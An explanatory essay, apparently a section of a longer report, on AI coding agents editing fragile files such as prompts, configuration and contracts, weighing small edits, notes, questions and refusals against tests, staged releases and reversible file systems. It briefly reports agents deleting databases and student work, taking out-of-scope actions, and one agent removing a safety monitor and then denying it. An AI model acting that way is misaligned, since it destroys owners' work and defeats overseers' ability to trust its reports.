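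In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earn a high reward. A repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned 0.1 minus its excess edit. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore earned 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.4 earned −0.3, which is less than a failed repair earned. This training taught the model to fix unfamiliar bugs with small edits and did not harm its general coding ability.

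When the researchers rewarded only working repairs and ignored their size, the excess was 0.189, almost four times as high. This suggests one reason models over-edit. If developers train a model mainly to pass tests, the training doesn't reward it for leaving the rest of the code alone, and extra checks may occasionally help it pass. The experiment used one small model, though, and companies don't train the leading models in exactly this way.

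The main tests cover only short Python functions with artificial bugs. The researchers also tried the trained models on real Java bugs, each confined to a single method (Java's equivalent of a function). The small model's edits averaged 35 tokens, down from 52, and it fixed 7.0% of the bugs, down from 7.4%. The habit of making smaller edits carried over to another programming language, but with so few successful repairs, this is weak evidence about everyday software work. The researchers didn't test whether the habit also carries over to configuration files, prompts or contracts.

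## Why small changes to prompts and configuration can do large harm

An unrequested change to a prompt or configuration file can affect everything a product does, because the whole system depends on those few lines every time it runs, whereas a change to a ten-line function affects only the code that uses it.

Suppose a shop's website waits up to 3,000 milliseconds for its payment provider, which usually answers in 800. If someone changes the limit to 30, the website times out on every payment before the provider answers. The file is still well formed and 30 is still a whole number, so a syntax check passes. A rule that rejects limits below 1,000 would catch the mistake, but only if someone had already written it.

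A prompt has no syntax to check, so the only way to find out what a new wording does is to run the model with it. The damage can also be harder to notice. A bad line in a prompt may make the model slightly worse at some tasks without affecting others, whereas the wrong time limit breaks every payment, so somebody will probably notice within minutes.

### One line in Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep most final answers under about 100 words. Opus 4.7, released the same day, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens.

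Staff had tested the limits for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations they ran. Later, while investigating complaints about quality, they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the limits on 20 April.

This line can't have caused most of the complaints, which began in early March. Anthropic traced them to three changes, only one of which was to a prompt.

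| Change | What changed | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | A setting | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Program code | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it, so the model became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits | The system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding, in combination with other prompt changes |

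The setting worked as Anthropic intended. Tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic later decided that this was the wrong tradeoff. Users could have switched back, but most kept the default. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the bug, so these checks didn't make ordinary code safe either.

A drop as small as 3% is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 80% of an evaluation's tasks with the old prompt and 77% with the new one. If each prompt gets a separate run of 500 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 0.05 level, the company would need about 2,900 tasks for each prompt. It could use fewer if it compared the prompts task by task.

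### How much wording matters

Early measurements suggested that prompts were extremely fragile. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the largest performance gap they found between two equivalent formats was 76 percentage points. Larger models were still sensitive to formatting, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

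The scoring method probably accounts for a good deal of this. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Google's small Gemma-2 model scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. That is impossible with so small a deviation, so it may be a misprint for 1.7.)

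This is good news for people who read the answers, but less so for products that pass them to another program. If a shipping program expects only a postcode and the model replies "The postcode is 04107", the program might reject an answer that a person would accept. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models and found that their sensitivity to format differed sharply, largely because a program could not parse some of the outputs.

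A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions the model was right with some of the 12 wordings and wrong with others. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models. A given wording was rarely the best or worst for every example, and the combination of wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples.

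Suppose an old prompt and a new one each handle 900 of 1,000 customer requests correctly, but the new one fails on 60 that the old one got right. If all 60 concern refunds, the edit has damaged refund handling even though the overall score is still 90%.

Running the same prompt repeatedly won't show how a small change in its wording affects the output. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a table of experimental results. Two similar prompts could each produce nearly the same list every time, yet the two lists had little in common. The overlap ranged from almost complete to minimal, depending on the model. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been a correct response to the wording.

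The effect also depends on the task. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested how well models imitate people in behavioural experiments. Rewording the prompt moved DeepSeek V3.2's score by 1.3 points on one experiment and 13.3 on another.

Tests of more recent models suggest that formatting matters most when a model is near its limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the same facts as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown, which marks headings and bullet points with simple symbols. Recall was nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. No format was best for every model.

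In a separate experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. With 80 or more, no model ever followed all of them. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each one 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. But someone who adds a rule to a long prompt can't assume that the model will obey both the new rule and all the old ones.

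Edits that damage a prompt's meaning seem to do more harm than edits that only change its format. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites work by Larbi and colleagues in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut coding success by 20–40%. But when *PromptResponse* (2026) put coding prompts into other formats without changing their meaning, performance sometimes rose slightly. Letting a model turn a short prompt into bullet points therefore probably carries little risk, as long as it keeps every requirement.

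### Instruction files written by models

Many coding agents can write their own instruction file, and their makers recommend this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 established tasks from popular Python projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added an instruction file. The agents worked with no file, with a model-written file or, in those 12 projects, with the developers' own file.

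| Who wrote the file | Projects | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Popular | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| A model | Lesser-known | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers | Lesser-known | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant. McMillan describes the study as finding that instruction files tend to reduce success, but the study's current version doesn't support that. The developers' files did beat the models' files (p = 0.038). Files from stronger models weren't reliably better, since they helped slightly on the popular projects and hurt slightly on the others.

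The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. A few words can evidently change an agent's behavior a lot without changing how many tasks it solves.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Over 288 runs, Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without an instruction file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% and 57%. With only 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points. Khatri's review of near misses suggests that the agents mostly failed at the programming itself, which extra information about the project wouldn't have fixed.

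One useful line that did stand out was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned, so it is only suggestive. But a model might cut this kind of detail when tidying the file.

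Both studies count the tasks an agent solves, which is weak evidence of whether a file keeps the agent away from fragile artifacts. If a model left out an off-limits rule when it wrote the file, the success rate would stay the same unless some task gave the agent a reason to do what the rule forbids.

### How rewriting loses detail

The risk is greater when a model rewrites the same instructions repeatedly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on how to operate simulated apps, such as email. After each step, a model rewrote the notes in full. By step 60 they had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

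This is a single case, and the researchers chose it to show why their method was needed. They argue that any system that has a model rewrite everything runs the same risk. They also cite earlier work in which automatic rewriting kept producing short, generic prompts that left out specialist detail.

A smaller version of this could easily happen in a project's instruction file. Suppose the file contains the rule "Never edit a migration that has already run. Create a new one with `make migration`." A model asked to tidy the file might shorten this to "Follow best practices for database changes." The new sentence is unobjectionable, but it leaves out which edit is dangerous and what to do instead. The developer might not notice until an agent edits an old migration.

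Zhang and colleagues address this by storing the instructions as separate numbered entries. A model suggests small additions and corrections, and an ordinary program merges them into the list, so the model never has to copy out the entries it isn't changing. They report that their method beat the alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

### Rewriting with a score

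Models can improve prompts when they have a way to measure the result. *GEPA* (2025) presents a program that tries a prompt on sample tasks, has a model review what went wrong, tests the changes the model suggests and combines the lessons from the best attempts. Across six tasks, changing only the prompts in this way beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs.

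In *PromptResponse*, however, coding prompts tuned by a language model did worse than the originals. A developer with a test set would discover this and keep the old prompt, but a developer without one might adopt the tuned version because it looked more professional.

Scoring a prompt, though, catches only the failures that the score measures. If an optimiser had scored Claude Code's prompt with the evaluations Anthropic first ran, the results would have given no grounds for rejecting the length limits, and the optimiser might have kept them because they saved tokens. A team that lets a model optimise a prompt therefore needs test cases for rare but serious failures as well as everyday requests. For an agent, one such case could be a task in which the easiest solution is to edit a protected file.

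### Two outages without AI editing

Configuration can bring down a large system without any help from AI. Cloudflare (2025), whose network handles traffic for a large number of websites, published a detailed account of its outage on 18 November 2025. A reasonable change to a database's permissions led to the failure in five steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers let database users see the details of some underlying tables, which those users could already access indirectly.
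2. A query ran every five minutes to build a file for the system that detects bots. It didn't specify which database it wanted, so it began to return duplicate rows.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that the system uses to recognise a bot. The new version listed more than 200.
4. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, as they did with each new version, because bots change their tactics quickly.
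5. The program that routes traffic had room for 200 features. When the file exceeded that limit, the program crashed.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and most traffic didn't recover until about 14:30. The permission change did what the engineers wanted, so someone reviewing only that change would have found nothing wrong. To predict the outage, the reviewer would have needed to know about an old query and a size limit in a third system.

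Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network kept failing and recovering, which led the team to suspect an attack. Engineers eventually restored an earlier version of the file.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 also began with data that spread faster than anyone could check it. In the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google says it had added new code to Service Control, which checks customers' usage limits and policies. Google released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no policy used it yet.

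Then someone added a policy with some fields left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and in every region Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had released the code carefully, but that didn't help because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's review of such outages, points out that each one needed both a software fault and a trigger. Cloudflare's program could have rejected the oversized file, and Google's could have handled a blank field. But the triggers were changes to permissions or data, which didn't go through the checks the companies apply to code. That helps explain why a developer might let an agent edit a function but not a setting, which may reach customers without the tests and staged release that a function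 usually goes through.

### Making a small change safer

A team can make a file less fragile without changing the file or the model, most usefully through tests, staged releases and quick ways to undo a change. These measures matter more as agents make more of the changes. The number of code changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% in data from 22,000 developers, according to the analytics company Faros AI, which paddo cites.

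A configuration test can be very simple. A program that rejected any file with more than 200 features and kept using the previous one would have produced a warning message instead of Cloudflare's outage. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as those it receives from users.

Prompt changes need larger tests because their effects are statistical. Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will add a trial period and a gradual release.

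A staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach. paddo reports that Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach every machine, while the hosting company Vercel releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault behind its outage before customers were affected.

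A staged release can make delegation worthwhile even if the agent's error rate stays the same. In the earlier example, an uncaught mistake in the production configuration did 6,000 minutes of harm, and letting the agent make the edit lost the developer 45 minutes on average. If a staged release exposes only 5% of customers before an alarm stops it, and the harm falls proportionally, to 300 minutes, the expected harm is 3 minutes per edit. Delegation then saves 12 minutes on average, so the developer has good reason to lift the ban.

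A staged rollout only works if the problem shows up during the early stages. Microsoft's worldwide Outlook and Teams outage in November 2026 involved a faulty update that had run everywhere for more than three months. According to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026), the fault caused trouble only when traffic rose while server capacity was down. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. Problems with a prompt can also appear late. Showing a new prompt to 5% of users for six hours reveals little if the only sign of trouble is complaints three weeks later.

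Quick reversal helps with the mistakes that get through. Stripe, a payments company, released changes to its payment systems 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases when they failed checks, according to paddo. Google's engineers found the cause of their outage within 10 minutes and deployed a switch to disable the faulty code within 40, according to Cyber Security News. Cloudflare had a good copy of its file all along, but its engineers didn't focus on restoring it until more than two hours after the errors began, because they first had to work out which change was responsible.

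Restoring the old text doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. When Anthropic removed the length limits from Claude Code's prompt, new sessions went back to the earlier instructions, but any worse code the agent had written during the four days the limits were in place stayed in users' projects.

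## Should models recognise fragile content and act more cautiously?

Tests and staged releases protect a fragile file only if its owner knows it needs protecting. A model could supply some of that caution by detecting signs that a file is fragile and editing it differently from an ordinary program. Whether it should depends a good deal on what "more cautiously" means.

### Four kinds of caution

A cautious model could make the smallest edit that satisfies the request, point out the risky lines, ask before changing them, or decline to edit the file. Making a small edit or pointing out risky lines doesn't interrupt the work. Asking stops it until someone answers, and declining leaves the user to make the edit.

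Take the request "tidy up this file", and suppose the file is this invented production configuration:

```
timeout_ms = 9000
retries = 3
db_host=db2.internal
timeout_ms = 3000
legacy_export = on
```

When a setting appears twice, the program keeps the last value in the file, so it currently waits 3,000 milliseconds. Sorting the lines alphabetically, an obvious way to tidy the file, would move the 9000 line below the 3000 line and triple the wait without changing any value. Deleting the duplicate is safe only if the model deletes the 9000 line. Another department may still rely on the export in the last line, even though it looks like a leftover.

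Now suppose the file is a contract that defines "Business Days" and uses the term throughout, except that clause 9.3 says "working days".

| Kind of caution | Production configuration | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest edit | Even out the spacing; keep every line, value and position | Fix spacing and fonts; keep every term, number and cross-reference |
| Point out risky lines | Also note that `timeout_ms` appears twice and that the order matters | Also note that clause 9.3 doesn't use the defined term |
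| Ask first | Ask which time limit is right before deleting either line | Ask whether the other side has already agreed to this wording |
| Decline | Leave the file alone and list changes for the developer to make | Leave the text alone and list suggestions for the lawyer |

When a request is vague, it is hard to say what the smallest edit is. In the over-editing experiment, the researchers knew the smallest repair because they had planted the bugs themselves. Nobody knows the smallest way to tidy a file, and a developer who wanted the duplicate gone will be disappointed to get only neater spacing. A note about the duplicate solves most of that problem, because the developer can then deal with it in seconds.

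The note is even more useful in the contract, where "working days" may be a slip or the parties may have meant something different in that clause. Without a note, changing the phrase to match the definition may move a deadline unnoticed, and leaving it alone may let a mistake remain until it leads to a lawsuit.

The useful question about the configuration is which value is right, while for the contract it is whether anyone has agreed to or signed the text, which the file may not show. If both sides have signed the contract, the model should not tidy it, because any change needs an amendment that both accept.

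That is one of the few cases where declining to edit makes sense. An old database migration is another, since the correct change belongs in a new file. In other cases, a refusal mostly shifts the risk to a person, who may well make the same mistake by sorting the lines by hand and tripling the wait.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its section on side effects tells models to prefer steps they can easily reverse. Before an irreversible step, they should consider backing up the data and doing a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing.

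One example in that section resembles a request to "tidy up this file". A user asks the model to clean up an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and disapproves of one in which it just starts deleting. But when a user has switched on automatic code changes and asks for a bug fix, OpenAI wants the model to edit the code without asking.

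The section lists actions, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to data, but not types of file or text, so configuration, contracts and prompts get no special treatment. It also covers only part of the problem of fragile files. If a user asks for a new time limit and the model writes "30ms" instead of "30s", the error isn't a side effect, because editing that line was the task. The instruction to tailor actions narrowly discourages over-editing, but it applies equally to a time limit and a heading.

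OpenAI released a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

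The section on side effects is now one of those defaults, so a model should be careful unless the user tells it to be less so. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list of changes, which moves the section from "root" level, where no user or developer can override a rule, to a level where the user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but also passes on an AI model's view that it changes little, because users could already authorise much the same things.

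Under the new edition, the model should also consider how a user might react to consequences they have overlooked. It may raise those consequences, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. For the configuration file, this favours a note about the repeated setting over silently deleting a line because the model assumes the developer would want it gone.

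The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. It adds that more detailed guidance on long autonomous tasks will probably follow. These passages, too, describe situations rather than types of file.

The same document tells Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information, not commands. A comment such as "do not change this value" therefore doesn't bind Claude by itself. It is still good evidence of what the owner wants, and a model that took the user's intentions seriously would rarely ignore it.

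Published scores don't yet show how well models follow these rules when they edit files. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of the conversations. But the test covers only text conversations, so the score doesn't reflect whether a model deletes files or alters settings. OpenAI uses separate internal tests to measure how its models behave as agents. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight the conversations by importance.

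Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* refers readers to the company's system cards, its published reports on its models, for ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. Constantin points out that, a week before publishing the Spec, OpenAI had reported a case in which an agent took out a safety monitor and later denied it.

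### The case for caution by default

People often learn what to keep off limits only after an agent has damaged it. Grigorev stopped letting his agent run Terraform commands after it deleted two and a half years of students' work. A first-time user has had no such accident and may not have written any rules, so a cautious default would protect them from the start.

Such caution would also cover some of what written rules miss, since most of the security rules in Yan's collection had no matching built-in control. Yan also cites a more direct test of defaults, in which an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from zero to 17.1% when researchers deleted a single sentence stating the task's scope. The clearly stated boundary apparently worked very well in that test, but people can't write one for a danger they haven't thought of.

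The model can often detect signs of danger in the text itself. In the examples above, these include a repeated setting, a capitalised term that one clause doesn't use, and a cross-reference to another clause. A "do not remove" comment is an even clearer sign. The model reads the whole file before editing it, whereas the person asking for a tidy-up may not have opened it for a year.

The mildest form of caution, asking a model to preserve what is already there, seems to have little downside. Zhu and colleagues found that asking models to preserve existing code made their edits smaller and their repairs slightly more successful. They suggest that the request leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence to preserve instead of something to improve on. Treating a contract that way would also be sensible, but nobody has tested whether the same request works there.

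### The case against

A model that judged fragility by file type would often be wrong. A file called `production.yaml` may belong to a tutorial, and a test project's `.env` file may contain only made-up passwords. Some comments in a program are risky to edit, even though the program ignores them. The licence notice at the top of a source file is a comment, and many licences require anyone who passes on the code to keep it. Other comments tell a checking tool to skip the next line, so deleting one can make an automatic check fail.

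Some of the facts that make an edit dangerous aren't in the file. A migration that has run in production looks identical to one that hasn't, and a draft contract may match the signed version word for word. This is a good reason not to guard every file with a certain name, but a much weaker reason not to point out a repeated setting that anyone can see.

The owner also has information the model lacks. Someone experimenting on a server they plan to delete tonight doesn't need warnings about downtime. If the model keeps asking anyway, it gives its own guess about the stakes more weight than the judgement of the person who will bear the consequences. This objection applies most strongly to refusals. A small edit with a note leaves every decision with the owner, who can ask for more.

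Asking too many questions causes a further problem. The October 2025 Model Spec warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything, and this has happened in practice. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had set the tool to approve actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

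In 31 reports, the approval request contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever that script contains. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a multi-part command with its own error checks. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that makes the replacement, which would have allowed the agent to edit any file in the same way.

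These reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how quickly attention fades. The best figures come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Those rates give a rough idea of how selective a model needs to be about asking questions. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits in a day, one of which would do 6,000 minutes of harm, and each question takes the owner a minute to answer.

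| | Asks about every edit | Asks about the 10 it judges riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it asks about the bad edit | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that the owner then refuses it | 10% | 17% |
| Harm prevented, on average | 600 minutes | 816 minutes |
| Time spent answering | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Net gain | 500 minutes | 806 minutes |

The 10% is roughly midway between the two rates in the experiment, because the owner starts the day alert and ends it tired. The 80% is invented. The two approaches would break even if the agent asked about the bad edit half the time. Ten edits chosen at random would include the bad one only 10% of the time, so the agent has to choose much better than chance for fewer questions to be safer.

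About 86% of the expected harm remains even with the selective agent, because the owner usually approves the bad edit. Real owners would probably catch more bad edits than testers working on someone else's code, but a safeguard that depends on a person noticing one bad request is weak, however well the model chooses its questions.

Many existing approval requests are unnecessary. The YOLO researchers gave several agents 112 routine single-operation tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. When the files were inside the project folder, the user had to give approval an average of 0.8 times per task in Claude Code, 0.7 in Copilot and 1.3 in Gemini CLI. Almost none of these requests can have been useful, since the user had just asked for that exact operation. Codex made none, because it let commands change project files freely inside a sandbox.

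The tools' fixed rules produced these requests, so the figures don't show how often a model using its own judgement would ask needlessly. The figures are also somewhat out of date, since Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode and asks much less often.

The arguments support making small edits and leaving brief notes by default in any file, because neither requires the agent to guess the file's type correctly or takes a decision away from the file's owner. Asking a question is worth the interruption when the answer would change the edit and a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, it is worth asking about the time limit if the agent is about to release the configuration to customers, but probably not if the developer will review the file first.

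### Holding changes back for review

Making mistakes easy to undo reduces the need for any of this caution. YoloFS, the file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, does this in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command. If the command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store. The agent sees the changed version, but the original stays as it was.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
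3. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS also asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places, such as the user's home folder. The request names the file instead of showing a complicated command, and the user's answer also applies to any later command that tries to open that file.

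To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. In one, a tool meant to check code for mistakes deleted source files. In another, a formatting tool deleted the documentation. Nobody told the agents to look for damage, but the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made it easier to spot.

In the tests without YoloFS, the agents were poor at anticipating danger. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took apart an unfamiliar program before running it and asked the user whether to proceed. Copilot also stopped to ask only once. Gemini CLI caused damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and it didn't mention the hidden damage when it asked.

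In three of the tasks, the harmful lines were in a single short script that the agent could have read first. These agents mostly ran the command without foreseeing the damage, though newer models may be more careful.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the files in 8 of the 11 tasks. The model was the same, so the improvement came from showing it what each command had done and letting it undo the changes. When the code checker deleted two files, for example, the agent remarked that this was unusual for such a tool and returned to the earlier snapshot.

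In one of the three misses, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal behaviour. In the other two, a command overwrote configuration files. In one of these, an installation script reset a settings file and a `.env` file to production defaults, and the agent labelled the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation."

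All eight successes involved deleted files or folders. Both tasks in which the only damage was overwritten configuration were misses. With so few tasks, this could be a coincidence. Three misses distributed at random would include both configuration tasks about one time in 18. But the pattern fits what DELEGATE-52 suggested, that readers notice missing content more easily than a plausible wrong value. A model that is good at noticing missing files may still be poor at protecting the files people most want protected.

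YoloFS kept the original files safe in all 11 tasks, but in those three the user had to notice the problem during the final review. The researchers used a program in place of a user, so the test doesn't show how many people would have noticed. Someone reviewing a long list of changes might accept a reset `.env` file, as the agent did.

On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, users had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, largely because work inside the project no longer needed approval. Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 interventions per task and completed every task.

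This count includes only requests an agent needs answered before it can continue, so it leaves out the final review. If each of these tiny tasks had ended with its own review, YoloFS would have needed about 1.4 interventions per task, more than Claude Code on its own. In ordinary work, one review can cover dozens of commands, so the saving is more realistic. The researchers didn't measure how long such a review takes or how many mistakes it catches.

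### What nobody can take back

Undoing a change works only while its effects stay within the system that recorded it. YoloFS can restore a deleted folder because it kept the original and nobody outside the session had relied on the deletion. It cannot recall a message that has already reached someone else.

Secrets are the clearest example. Once an agent has read a password and sent it to the company that runs the model, restoring the file doesn't undo the disclosure. This is why YoloFS asks before an agent opens sensitive files. The owner can limit the damage from a leaked password by replacing it, but can't do the same for a customer's medical history.

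Once a lawyer submits a court filing, a later correction doesn't undo what the judge has already read. A signed contract is even harder to fix, because restoring an earlier version on the customer's computer doesn't change what the supplier agreed to, and the supplier may prefer the version with the mistake.

Until someone signs or submits them, though, both documents are ordinary files, so holding changes back for review works well. A model could tidy a copy of the contract and leave the original with the lawyer, who would compare the two just before signing. The lawyer would then see every change together and give the important approval once. Asking permission for each comma would use up the lawyer's attention well before that review.

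Software can also take irreversible actions that a file system can't guard against. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so through a web request to Railway, so holding back changes to local files would not have stopped it. The YOLO researchers acknowledge that such connections need separate protection. Railway now provides this for deleted volumes with a 48-hour delay, and an email service can similarly hold each message for a minute before sending it. Where no delay is possible, as with a payment that settles at once, it is worth having the model interrupt the user to ask first.
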